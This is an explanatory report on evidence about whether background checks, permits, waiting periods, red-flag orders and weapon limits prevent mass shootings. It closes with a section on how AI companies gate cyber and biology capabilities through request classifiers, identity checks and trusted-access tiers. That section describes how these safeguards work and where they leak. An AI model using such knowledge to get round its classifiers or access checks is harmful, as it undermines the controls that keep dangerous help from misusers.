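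The attackers had 23.4 times the odds of a past denial. The interval around that ratio is wide because there were only 22 attackers, and a few different cases could have put the ratio near 5 or above 100. The small sample also meant that the researchers had to look at one factor at a time, so they couldn't test, for example, whether the link with denials would remain after adjusting for criminal history. The existence of a link is fairly secure, since even the low end of the interval is a large effect, but its size is uncertain.

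A ratio of 23 doesn't justify treating everyone who fails a check as a suspect, because future attackers are so rare among applicants. In the example above, about one application in 4.5 million came from a future attacker. Multiplying that rate by 23.4 gives about one in 190,000 for denied applications. Agencies refused 371,000 applications in 2021, so on these rough numbers a year's denials would include around two future attackers.

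The finding doesn't count against the checks either. All 22 attackers had failed a check at some point, but each had also passed at least one, since the researchers looked only at authorized buyers. People who gave up after being refused could not have entered the sample. We can therefore learn something from the study about how attackers who got through differ from ordinary buyers, but not how many people a denial stopped.

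The team also examined how all 55 attackers got their guns, legally or not. Guns obtained close to the attack were more likely to be rifles or shotguns, to come from another state, and to come from somewhere other than a licensed dealer. Some of the attackers who avoided legal channels could have bought lawfully, according to UC Davis Health, and may have wanted to leave less of a trail. Watching purchases closely might encourage more people to avoid legal channels.

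Laqueur notes that a smaller share of the California attackers had made an authorized purchase than in national data, and suggests that the state's strict laws may be the reason. That would fit the fourth row of the table, where disqualifying more people lowers the legal share. But the smaller share is weak evidence for this explanation, because the state's records mostly omit rifles and shotguns sold before 2014. An attacker who legally bought only a rifle before then would usually be missing from them.

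### Forecasting violent crime among buyers

The project originally aimed to forecast mass shootings with machine learning, but 22 cases were far too few to train a model. The team instead built a model for more common crimes, using records of 2,984,719 people who had legally bought handguns in California. About 1.9 percent of them were later arrested for a major violent crime (homicide, robbery, aggravated assault or rape). That share is thousands of times larger than any plausible share of future mass shooters, so a model has cases to learn from.

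The researchers gave the model each buyer's arrest history, purchases, age, race and sex. They trained it on 70 percent of the buyers and tested it on the other 30 percent. The 5 percent of buyers it ranked riskiest accounted for about a fifth of the major violent crimes. Close to one in ten of the riskiest 1 percent committed such a crime. Of the riskiest 0.01 percent, 13 percent committed one within five years.

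That last group is at least seven times as dangerous as the average buyer, but it is tiny. If the figure comes from the test buyers, 0.01 percent of them is about 90 people, and 13 percent of 90 is about 12. The other 78 or so were not arrested for anything of that kind within five years. Narrowing the riskiest 1 percent to a group one-hundredth the size raised the rate only from about 10 to 13 percent, which suggests the model had little useful information left.

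The strongest predictor among the purchase records was how recently the person had bought a handgun, followed by the number of handguns, the time since a denial and the number of denials. Laqueur interprets the first as a sign that some people buy legally with a crime already in mind. A companion analysis of 1.2 million younger buyers compared the 6,153 who were arrested for gun violence with the other buyers. Buyers who had been arrested in the three years before a purchase had close to six times the risk. Details of the purchase, such as a cheap handgun, mattered mainly for people with no criminal record, about whom a background check reveals the least.

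Laqueur calls the forecasting results preliminary and the model a "proof of concept" that no one should use as the basis for direct action, but suggests that police could use such a score alongside other information when they already have a threat to assess. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, the researchers could not tell when someone had left the state, and California's rules are strict enough that the results may not apply in other states.

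The same team did better with a narrower question. *Predicting Crime Guns* (Laqueur et al., 2024) scored individual handgun sales by how likely the gun was to end up in criminal hands. Of the 47 sales in the test data with the most extreme scores, police recovered 35 of the guns within a year. That accuracy is impressive, but the model achieved it by flagging only 47 sales, and recovered guns are much more common than massacres.

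Knowing about a gun purchase may still help people who are already worried about someone. *Weapon Acquisition and the Pathway to Violence* (2026), a guide from the research organization CNA, examined 16 attackers and found that some time usually passed between the purchase and the attack, probably enough for other preparations. It advises threat-assessment teams to treat a purchase as one possible indicator of risk and never as a definitive sign that an attack is near.

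### What the two political sides claim

Opponents of new gun laws often cite the purchase data after an attack. At a Senate hearing in 2021, after mass shootings in Atlanta and Boulder, Senator Ted Cruz complained that Democrats kept proposing "a bunch of laws that would do nothing to stop these murders," ABC7 reported. Supporters sometimes make arguments that are easy for these critics to attack. After a gunman killed eight people at a mall in Allen, Texas, in 2023, President Biden said the attack strengthened the case for universal background checks. Reason's *The Allen Massacre Underlines the False Promise of 'Universal Background Checks'* pointed out that the gunman had been a licensed armed security guard and had therefore passed a check.

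Lott has made the boldest version of the critics' claim. In *What type of gun control will actually make us safer?*, Lott (2019) told Congress on September 18, 2019, that universal checks would not have stopped a single mass public shooting this century. The Washington Times later reported his claim that they would have stopped none of the 101 attacks he counted from 1998 to 2023.

The Midland and Odessa attack, 18 days before his testimony, is the obvious counterexample. The data he cited to Congress ended in June 2019, so they left out the attack, but the later claim covers it. The gunman had failed a dealer's check and then bought his rifle from a private seller. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas (*Man Who Sold Midland/Odessa Shooter AR-15 Used in Massacre Pleads Guilty*), the seller ran no checks on any of his customers. In four years, he had unknowingly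 supplied three other people whom the law barred from having guns: a felon, a man under felony indictment and an immigrant in the country unlawfully.

Lott's claim holds in this case only if the seller would also have ignored a universal rule. He might have, since he was already breaking the law by dealing without a license. But he sold guns in the parking lot of a sporting goods store for a profit of $100 to $200 each, and prosecutors described the illegal sales as inadvertent, so he may just have been careless, and might have followed a simpler rule. Nobody can know whether he would have, so Lott's "none" is too strong.

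The word "few" is much easier to defend. A New York Times analysis, quoted on The Violence Project's website, found at least four attackers since 1999 who had avoided a check that the proposed law would have required, or about 4 percent of the shootings it covered. In the Rockefeller data, 7 percent of attackers with a known source got their main gun in a private sale, and some of those would have passed a check anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *How many mass shootings might have been prevented by stronger gun laws?* gave a higher number, 16 of 167 shootings since 1966. But its example was the Charleston attack, in which the gunman bought from a licensed dealer, so some of the 16 did not involve private sales.

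Like the 77 percent figure, all these counts include only attacks that happened, so they omit any that state laws already requiring checks on private sales may have prevented. Lott's claim is about extending checks to private sales, so even if it were entirely right, it would show nothing about the existing dealer checks.

Lott also told Congress that at least 96 percent of denials, and probably more than 99 percent, are mistakes caused by similar names. If he were right, the checks could have stopped few attackers. But the number of denials the FBI overturned in 2023 was only about 5 percent of the number it issued that year. Some wrongly denied buyers never appeal, but the true error rate would have to be about twenty times that to match his figure.

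Gun-control groups make the opposite mistake. Everytown's *Twelve Years of Mass Shootings in the United States* found 74 shootings in which at least one attacker was legally barred from having a gun, and says that the 364 deaths in them "may have been prevented" by stronger checks. This assumes that everyone who is refused a gun gives up. The 74 shootings also include some by people who were barred only after they bought the gun, so no check at the time of sale could have stopped them.

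The founders of the Violence Project, whose data produced the 77 percent figure, have used the data to argue for more gun control. The Violence Project's *Five Gun Reforms Could Prevent Most Mass Shootings* (2020) cites the Los Angeles Times result that five measures together could have prevented 146 of the 167 shootings, or 87 percent. Reason coincidentally derived the same percentage from the same database to argue that checks are no obstacle. The two figures do not conflict, because red flag laws alone account for 141 of the 146 shootings. The newspaper also warned that there was no guarantee any of the laws would have worked.

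The New York Times analysis found that four measures "might have changed the course" of 35 shootings since 1999, about a third of those it covered. Private-sale checks might have made a difference in only four of the 35. Reason's *Would These 4 Gun Controls Prevent Mass Shootings?* called the analysis "excessively optimistic" but granted that the newspaper was asking the right question.

Fox expects new laws to prevent perhaps one mass shooting a year, but supports stricter gun control because it might reduce gun violence overall. Experts on both sides of the 2021 debate also told ABC7 that the focus on mass shootings distorts the larger problem. For example, nearly all of the 371,000 applications that agencies refused after background checks in 2021 came from people who would never have committed a mass shooting even if approved, so any good those refusals did was almost entirely in preventing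 ordinary crime.

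## Which other gun controls reach attackers who would pass a check?

At least 38 percent of the attackers in the Rockefeller team's data passed a background check and had nothing on record that barred them from having a gun, so better records would not have stopped them. Other controls might have: more information about the buyer, a waiting period, a court order to take the gun away, or a limit on what anybody could buy. There is good evidence that some of these controls reduce gun deaths overall, but the evidence for mass shootings is much thinner because there are so few attacks to count.

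### Extra checks on buyers under 21

Many mass shooters are very young. The median age of people who attack schools is 18, according to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence. It also cites a New York Times count in which people under 21 committed six of the nine deadliest mass shootings between 2018 and June 2022. After the Buffalo and Uvalde attacks, some members of Congress tried and failed to raise the minimum age for buying a semiautomatic rifle to 21. Congress compromised on the longer check for buyers aged 18 to 20, which adds inquiries to state offices and local police and went nationwide in January 2023.

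The Trace obtained early totals from the FBI. Later ones come from the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Marks More Than 500 Illegal Firearm Purchases Stopped* (2024) and from the same department's *Fact Sheet* on the law's second anniversary:

| Total up to | Under-21 checks | Denials | Denials found only through the extra inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 116,349 | 1,100 | 253 |
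| Early January 2024 | over 200,000 | over 1,900 | 527 |
| June 2024 | over 260,000 | not published | 800 |

By June 2024, the extra inquiries had produced about one additional denial for every 325 checks. The rate seems to have risen from about one in 460 checks in the first months to about one in 220 in the first half of 2024. These figures are rough because the totals are rounded, but local offices may have become better at answering the inquiries. The FBI did not track denials by age before the change, so we don't know whether young buyers now fail checks more often overall.

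Some of the gain comes from the calls making up for poor record-keeping, rather than from juvenile records. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a sheriff's report led the FBI to a conviction for felony rape. In another, the buyer was in jail facing several charges, including robbery. A complete national database would have contained both facts.

In one example, the FBI refused a sale under the mental health category after police reported that the buyer had made suicidal threats and that they had taken the buyer to a psychiatric center for emergency detention. The refusal looks doubtful because federal rules do not count a stay for observation as a commitment. It was correct only if the case involved more than the press release describes.

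*Biden's FBI Boasts About its Young Adult Waiting Period* (2024), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, objects to the whole scheme. It points out that lawful young buyers wait about four days on average for approval, while the FBI needs only about two days to refuse someone. It also argues that many juvenile court rulings are not convictions under federal law, so searching for them invites wrongful refusals. The second point is stronger, since the Justice Department's own examples include a refusal based on juvenile rulings, under a state law that disqualifies people for them. The delay matters less for most buyers, although it may be serious for someone who needs a gun for protection.

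For mass shootings, the main limit is that the FBI still needs a legal reason to refuse a sale, as the Buffalo case showed. An attacker like the Buffalo gunman would probably get his rifle a few days later.

An age limit stops underage buyers even if they would pass a background check, but the federal limit for handguns is getting weaker. In September 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that the ban on dealers selling handguns to people aged 18 to 20 is unconstitutional. It argued that these adults can vote, serve on juries and face the draft, and that the government cannot show a historical tradition of such a restriction. The next day the Justice Department announced that it would not criminally enforce the ban (Pantazi 2026, *DOJ won't enforce handgun ban for 18- to 20-year-olds*). The law is still on the books, and states can still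 set their own age limits.

### Permits to purchase

Permit-to-purchase licensing requires buyers to apply to an authority before buying a gun. Depending on the state, applicants may have to appear in person, give fingerprints, take a safety course or wait several weeks. Fingerprints help officials avoid mistaken identity and catch applicants who lie about who they are. Applying in person also gives an official a chance to notice something odd.

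The most relevant study is *Evidence Concerning the Regulation of Firearms Design, Sale, and Carrying on Fatal Mass Shootings in the United States* (Webster, McCourt and colleagues, 2020). It used the FBI's homicide data and other public databases to count shootings from 1984 to 2017 in which at least four people were killed. It then compared the rate of these shootings between states and over time, adjusting for other differences. States that required gun buyers to apply in person to the police or give fingerprints had a rate 56 percent lower than other states. Laws that only extended checks to private sales made no detectable difference.

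There are good reasons to doubt that a permit system alone could produce a reduction as large as 56 percent. Only a few states adopted or dropped licensing during those years, so the estimate probably depends on comparisons between states like New Jersey and Texas, which differ in much more than their permit laws. The study also counts men who kill their families at home and shootings during other crimes, which licensing may well reduce without doing much to prevent planned attacks on crowds. The FBI's homicide data also have serious errors, including the omission of the Sutherland Springs attack, and the researchers could only partly correct these errors with other sources.

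The evidence on ordinary gun deaths is stronger because it follows individual states through a change in the law. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States, 1985–2017* (McCourt et al., 2020) examined Connecticut, which introduced licensing in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed it in 2007. It compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the change. Gun homicide was about 28 percent lower in Connecticut than in its comparison mix and about 47 percent higher in Missouri. The study found no clear benefit in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended checks without introducing a license.

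The effect is persuasive because it runs in opposite directions when a state adds the law and when a state removes it. Still, these are two states, and the 47 percent would also reflect anything else that changed in Missouri after 2007.

Permits have a history of unequal enforcement. North Carolina required one from 1919 until the legislature repealed it in 2023, and for most of that time local sheriffs decided whether applicants had good moral character. Nicholas Gallo's *Misfire* (2021), a law review article, found that Wake County officials rejected Black applicants at about three times the rate of white applicants. The complaint about discrimination was real, though some supporters of repeal simply opposed gun control.

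Removing officials' discretion prevents this kind of discrimination, but it also means they cannot refuse someone who has a clean record and frightens everyone who knows him. The Supreme Court pushed states toward fixed criteria in its 2022 *Bruen* decision, which struck down New York's discretionary rule for carrying handguns. The decision left room for carry permits with objective requirements, but warned that long waits or very high fees could still be unlawful. In 2023 a federal judge upheld Oregon's new permit to purchase, The Trace reported.

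### Attackers who got licenses abroad

Most rich countries license gun owners, and their officials can usually ask much more than an American dealer can. Attackers have gotten through these systems too.

In March 2019 an Australian man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had held a New Zealand firearms license since 2017. To get it he took a safety test, and police interviewed him at home and spoke to two referees. Police guidance called for one referee to be a close relative. His sister lived in Australia, so licensing staff instead accepted a friend he knew mainly through online gaming and the friend's parent.

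New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry reported in 2020 that the police had not met their own administrative standards, because staff did not properly establish how well the friend who vouched for the attacker knew him. It is unclear whether a better interview would have stopped him, since he had no criminal record and a relative might have vouched for him too.

The commission also described a loophole in the weapon rules. An ordinary license allowed a semiautomatic rifle only with a small magazine (the container that feeds cartridges into the gun), but anyone could buy a large magazine without a license. Parliament banned most semiautomatic guns and large magazines within a month of the attack, and a buyback collected more than 56,000 guns. A 2020 law shortened first licenses from ten years to five and created a national register of guns.

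In June 2025 a 21-year-old killed ten people at his former school in Graz, Austria, with a pistol and a shotgun that he owned legally. He had passed the psychological test that Austria requires for a handgun permit. The army had earlier found him psychologically unfit for military service, but data protection rules kept it from telling the authority that issues gun permits.

This case is closer to Virginia Tech than to Las Vegas, because another government office already had the important fact. In the autumn of 2025, Austria responded by letting the army share its medical findings with the gun authorities. It also raised the minimum age for handguns from 21 to 25, made the psychological tests stricter and extended the wait before a first-time buyer gets a gun from three days to four weeks. Young men may be less honest with an army doctor if their answers can be shared.

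On December 14, 2025, a father and son allegedly opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people with legally owned guns, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bondi Beach antisemitic attack inquiry recommends gun reform* (2026). The father had the license, so the police must have judged him "fit and proper" to have one, as the Sporting Shooters Association of Australia noted. The security service had examined the son in 2019 because of his associates and decided he was not a continuing threat.

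Australian law also requires a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, but Predavec, Campbell and Grundy (2026) found in *The hole in Australia's gun laws* that paid membership of a shooting club is enough in most of the country. In New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, up to 253,000 licenses list sport shooting or recreational hunting as a reason, yet fewer than 36,000 people there did either in 2025. Some of the gap must be people who shoot rarely or have stopped, but the requirement filters out almost no one when nobody checks the reason later.

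The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Firearms regulation* had identified gaps years earlier in how the registry that runs the state's system decided on license suspensions and assessed reasons for buying guns.

New South Wales responded to the Bondi attack mainly by limiting each person to four guns, with exceptions. The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reported that owners could sell the excess to the government from November 2 for up to A$1,000 a gun. The father had six registered guns. Four would have been enough for two attackers, so the limit would not have prevented this attack, though it might make a future one a little less deadly. A proposed national rule that only citizens may have licenses would have barred him, because he was not a citizen. It would also bar many harmless people, and it would not stop dangerous citizens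 from getting licenses.

The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) recommended that governments prioritize the buyback and a stronger national agreement on firearms. This angered gun owners because the same report found that gaps in the law had not held back the police or the intelligence agencies. Sporting Shooter's *Royal Commission says pre-Bondi laws were no problem* calls this a contradiction.

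The objection is weak, because the finding was about whether agencies had the legal power to act against the attackers, while the recommendation was about how many guns are available to people whom no agency suspects. The objection is stronger against the speed of the state's new laws, which parliament passed on Christmas Eve. In November 2026, a survivor of the attack defended the restrictions at a parliamentary hearing on repealing them, according to The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026). The commission's final report is due by December 14, 2026.

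### Do countries with licensing have fewer mass shootings?

Three attackers were licensed, so licensing can fail. We can't judge from these cases how often it works, because a list of attacks leaves out everyone whom the police turned away or who never applied. The same gap limits what we can learn about American background checks.

Comparing rates between countries avoids that problem but brings in others. James Alan Fox's figure of seven or eight attacks a year in the United States is about 0.022 per million people. At that rate, Australia would have had about 15 mass public shootings between 1997 and 2025. It seems to have had two in which at least four people were shot dead in public, a shooting spree in Darwin in 2019 and the Bondi attack. The American rate was lower early in that period, but even ten expected attacks would be well above two.

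New Zealand is too small for the same comparison to show that it is safer. At the American rate, it would have had about three attacks between 1998 and 2025, and it had one. Even at that rate, it would have had one or none by chance almost a quarter of the time.

The Australian difference is probably real, but licensing is only one possible cause. Civilians have about 120 guns per 100 people in the United States, 26 in New Zealand and 14 in Australia, according to the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva. Australia also made several changes at once after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. It largely banned semiautomatic rifles for civilians, bought back roughly 650,000 guns, tightened licensing and introduced a 28-day wait.

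Comparing Australia before and after its 1996 reforms is cleaner. In *Fatal Firearm Incidents Before and After Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement Banning Semiautomatic Rifles* (2018), Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to the reforms, and none in the next 22. In *Mass Shootings in Australia and New Zealand* (2011), McPhedran and Baker had already objected that New Zealand also went more than a decade without a mass shooting, although it hadn't banned the same guns. The Christchurch attack later weakened that objection. The reforms as a whole probably reduced mass shootings in Australia, but nobody can say how much of the reduction came from licensing and how much from having fewer guns.

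### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays every buyer, including one with a clean record. It could prevent a shooting if the buyer calms down, or if someone notices the purchase and acts before the gun arrives.

The often quoted finding that mass shooters bought their guns an average of 54 days before the attack comes from a 2024 study by Williams, Tzani and Ioannou, which CNA summarizes in its guide for threat-assessment teams. The study covered 16 lone attackers who had bought a gun legally, killed at least four people, and had a publicly known purchase date. The gaps ranged from four days, in Uvalde, to 368 days, in Parkland.

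Without the Parkland case, the average falls from 54 days to about 33 for the other 15 attackers. Both figures are far below the Rockefeller team's average of 430 days, which covers many more guns, including some that the attackers had owned for decades. Press reports may also be more likely to give a purchase date when it is very recent, which would make the 54-day average too low.

Most attackers would have outlasted a typical waiting period. In three of the 16 cases, the attacker bought the gun four to seven days before the attack, in Texas, Florida and Colorado, which have waiting periods of three days or fewer. A ten-day wait like California's would have delayed at least those three. Whether the delay would have prevented any attacks depends on whether the attackers were acting on a passing impulse, and people who plan a massacre usually aren't.

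Waiting periods work better against ordinary violence. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared states as they adopted and dropped such laws between 1970 and 2014, and estimated that the laws cut gun homicides by about 17 percent. That is a surprisingly large effect for a delay of a few days, and other changes in those states may explain part of it. But Ludwig and Cook's result for suicides among older people also suggests that waiting periods reduce gun deaths.

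The usual objection to mandatory waiting periods is that they also delay people in danger, such as a woman who wants a gun tonight because her former partner has threatened to kill her. Some states make exceptions for such cases. Courts are also becoming less willing to uphold waiting periods. In August 2025, a federal appeals court panel held that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violated the Second Amendment.

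Waiting periods are less useful when the attacker buys the gun long before the attack. A longer gap gives other people more time to notice warning signs, but that helps only if they can act on them.

### Taking guns away after approval

An extreme risk protection order lets a court act on a warning about someone who has no disqualifying record. In a typical state, police or relatives ask a judge for the order and describe the threats or behavior that worry them. The judge can issue a temporary order immediately, before the person has a chance to respond. A full hearing follows within a few weeks, and an order issued after that hearing usually lasts up to a year. While an order is in force, the person must give up any guns and will fail a background check. More than 20 states have such laws.

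This addresses the failures at Parkland, Buffalo and Lewiston more directly than any other control. It can't reach an attacker who gives no warning, as in Las Vegas, and the Rockefeller team found warning signs in only 171 of 370 shootings.

*Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute et al., 2019) examined the first three years of California's law on these orders, using court records for 159 of 414 cases. In 21 of the 159, someone had sought the order at least partly to prevent a mass shooting, usually after an explicit threat. The researchers searched for later violence by the people subject to those 21 orders and found no mass shootings, other homicides or suicides.

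Zeoli and colleagues (2022) examined a much larger set of petitions in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders in Response to Threats of Multiple Victim/Mass Shooting in Six U.S. States*. Of 6,787 cases, 662, or about 10 percent, involved a threat to kill at least three people. Schools were the most common target, followed by businesses and then by partners and their families. Police and courts regularly use the orders for this kind of threat, but the study does not show how many of the 662 threats would have been carried out, because it described the petitions and not what happened afterwards.

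### Why threats without attacks prove little

It is tempting to count each of the 21 California cases as a prevented massacre. But most people who threaten a mass shooting never attempt one, with or without a court order. The question is how many attacks to expect among 21 such people if the orders had no effect at all:

| If this share of people who make such threats would attack | Expected attacks among 21 people | Chance of no attack even if orders do nothing |
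|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 11% |

Nobody knows what share of threats would be carried out without an order. If it is 1 in 100, we would expect no attacks among 21 people even without the orders. Threats would have to be serious very often before the lack of attacks started to look like evidence that the orders work.

A larger group would help. If 662 people had made such threats and 1 in 100 would have attacked without intervention, we would expect about seven attacks, so finding none would be strong evidence that intervening had worked. Researchers would need to follow all 662 for years. They would also need to compare them with people who made similar threats but did not get an order, because the police may also arrest the people they seek orders against or take them to a hospital, which could prevent attacks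 too. It would be unethical to choose dangerous people at random to keep their guns, but some judges and counties grant orders far more readily than others, and a careful study could use that difference.

There is better evidence on how extreme risk protection orders affect suicide than on how they affect mass shootings, because suicides are much more common. Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, estimated that the orders prevented about one suicide for every 17 issued, based on the methods people under an order had used to attempt suicide and how often each method is fatal. Post, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy*, also say the orders may do more to prevent suicides and domestic killings than public mass shootings.

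The rights objection is serious because a judge can take away a person's guns before that person has had a chance to respond. A relative with a grudge can exaggerate, and the person may have committed no crime. Supporters reply that a hearing soon follows and that waiting for it would leave the guns in place during the most dangerous days. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person. The order in that case was issued after notice and a hearing, so the ruling leaves open how far states can go before a hearing.

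The more common problem is that nobody asks for an order. An Associated Press analysis in 2022 found that 19 states and the District of Columbia had used their laws to remove guns fewer than ten times per 100,000 adults since 2020. Some Colorado sheriffs publicly refused to enforce their state's law. How often these laws remove guns and protect people therefore depends heavily on the local police.

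States can also withdraw their own approval of a gun owner. Illinois, where the Aurora attack happened, is considering a bill that would widen its powers to do so. NRA-ILA, which opposes the bill, reported that the state senate passed it 44 to 8 in November 2026, and said it would create new authority to revoke cards and make it harder for people to regain their rights. As in Aurora, someone would still have to collect the guns after a card was revoked.

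### Limits on the weapon

Limits on weapons apply to every owner, so nobody has to predict who is dangerous, and the low base rate that makes screening tests fail is not a problem. But nearly all of the owners they restrict would never hurt anyone.

From September 1994 to September 2004, federal law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns that it defined as assault weapons, along with magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep those they already owned. The case for the magazine limit is that an attacker with smaller magazines has to reload more often, and each pause gives people a chance to run or fight back. The gunman who shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson in 2011 was trying to reload when bystanders tackled him. But the panel that reviewed the Virginia Tech attack concluded that a ten-round limit would not have made much difference there,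 because the gunman could have reloaded quickly.

Post and colleagues tested whether the federal ban reduced mass public shootings. They took 170 shootings from the Violence Project's data for 1966 to 2019 and calculated a five-year moving average of the number per year. They fitted a model in which the trend could change when the ban began and again when it ended, adjusting for population and the homicide rate. Each year of the ban, the number of shootings fell another 0.187 below what the model otherwise predicted. Over ten years, that gap adds up to about ten shootings, close to their estimate of 11 prevented. They also estimated that keeping the ban would have prevented another 30 by 2019.

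The estimate has several weaknesses, and together they are serious:

- The ban applied to the whole country, so the only comparison is with a projected trend. The Brady Act's checks began in the same year, and this model can't separate the two.
- Two neighboring five-year averages share four of their five years. The data therefore contain much less independent information than they appear to, which makes the result look more certain than it is.
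- Millions of older guns and magazines stayed in circulation. A quick fall in attacks is hard to explain if attackers could still get them.
- One of the paper's own counts seems to be wrong. It gives 81 shootings for the five years to 2019, but its other figures imply something closer to 25.

Earlier research by Christopher Koper, Jeffrey Roth and colleagues found that the ban had little or no effect on gun homicide. Post and colleagues reply that mass shootings are under 1 percent of homicides, so any effect on them would be too small to detect in the total. They are right, and the same problem made the Brady Act hard to evaluate. The earlier studies therefore don't rule out an effect on mass shootings, but this doesn't show that there was one.

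The evidence is a little better for banning large magazines than for banning assault weapons. Webster and colleagues found that states banning large magazines had a rate of fatal mass shootings 48 percent lower than other states, while bans on assault weapons made no detectable difference. This fits with attackers using large magazines more often than assault weapons. Post and colleagues cite a study by Koper in which 19 percent of mass public shootings with at least four deaths involved a large magazine and 10 percent an assault weapon. In another study they cite, of shootings with at least six deaths, the shares were 67 and 26 percent.

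Those figures do not prove that large magazines cause more deaths, because attackers who want to kill more people may choose them. The 48 percent also comes from the same comparison between states as the doubtful 56 percent for permits. RAND's rating of "limited evidence" for magazine bans seems about right.

Australian civilians have had very little legal access to semiautomatic rifles since 1996, but the attackers at Bondi still killed 15 people. A weapon limit may reduce deaths in an attack or discourage some attackers, but it doesn't make an attack impossible.

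The Supreme Court is now considering whether American states can keep such limits. On December 2, 2026, the justices heard challenges to bans on AR-15s and similar rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, which includes Chicago. They appeared closely divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026). Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second* (2026) reported that about a dozen states and several cities have a stake in the outcome.

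Opponents of assault weapon bans argue that the Second Amendment protects guns in common use. Justice Clarence Thomas has called the AR-15 "America's most common civilian rifle." Seidel reports in *Assault weapons ban case could hinge on two 2nd Amendment rulings* that survivors of the 2022 attack on a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, asked the Court to uphold the bans. One said she would never have thought a single person with a gun had done it. The case concerns rifles, and a ruling's effect on magazine limits will depend on the Court's reasoning.

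## How do AI companies and governments check who gets dangerous capabilities?

Some gun laws try to keep dangerous people away from guns, and others limit which guns anyone may own. The companies that make the strongest AI models combine the two approaches for a few dangerous skills. The public gets a version that refuses or limits help in those areas, and approved customers get a less restricted one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this trusted access.

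The restrictions mostly cover cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic warns on the product page for its strongest public model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that people could misuse such a model to launch wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons.

Checking is difficult because defenders need the same skills as attackers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched OpenAI's scheme, gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code." The same answer would help a programmer who wants to repair the weak points and a thief who has copied the code and wants to break in.

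OpenAI researchers later used a cybersecurity model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to break through one of V8's protective barriers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The researchers reported the flaws to Google, but someone with malicious intent could have kept them secret and exploited them.

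### Judging the request or the person

A company can try to judge each request. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the main model when a request looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and ambiguous ones, such as finding software flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

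Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model, knowing that this would block more legitimate work. Stricter screening of gun buyers likewise blocks more legitimate purchases.

A classifier sees the request but usually cannot tell who is asking or why. Companies therefore also check the customer. Banks call this a know-your-customer check (KYC), and it may cover the customer's identity, employer and purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, an identity-checking company, to examine documents. These were their main schemes in late 2026:

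| Scheme | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organization verification | Photo ID, business records or both | Some advanced models and features |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Photo ID or business records, intended use | Fewer refusals in defensive security work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | The organization and its security work, with stronger verification | Models trained for cybersecurity, including authorized attacks |
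| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Identity, employer, research purpose | Wider use of its general models for biology |
| Anthropic identity verification | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie, or business records | "Certain capabilities" |
| Anthropic verification programs | The organization and its security or research purpose | Claude Mythos 5.2, and fewer blocks on some other models |

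### OpenAI's checks

Most ChatGPT users never show an ID, but OpenAI compares new sign-ups with international sanctions lists, which name people and organizations that governments have restricted. Persona, which runs the search, says in an undated marketing piece that OpenAI thought it excessive to ask everybody for a government ID, and that the software handles more than 99 percent of users automatically.

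The two companies also adjusted the matching rules until hits fell by over 40 percent. That spares people who share a name with someone on a list, but it could also let a listed person through. The FBI's name searches have the same problem. In any case, governments write sanctions lists for foreign policy and security reasons, and most potential cybercriminals are not on them.

OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that month that verification would give organizations access to advanced models. Under OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, a person may have to show a physical government ID and take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organization. A business gives its legal name and address and describes its activities or intended use of the models. OpenAI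 may compare these details with official registration or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening," a term it does not explain.

Help with hacking requires a further application. OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber program Daybreak and runs it in two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as studying malicious software or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks, such as penetration tests, in which a company has experts try to break into its own systems.

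An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but it doesn't prevent misuse by the approved user. Individuals currently cannot apply for Red.

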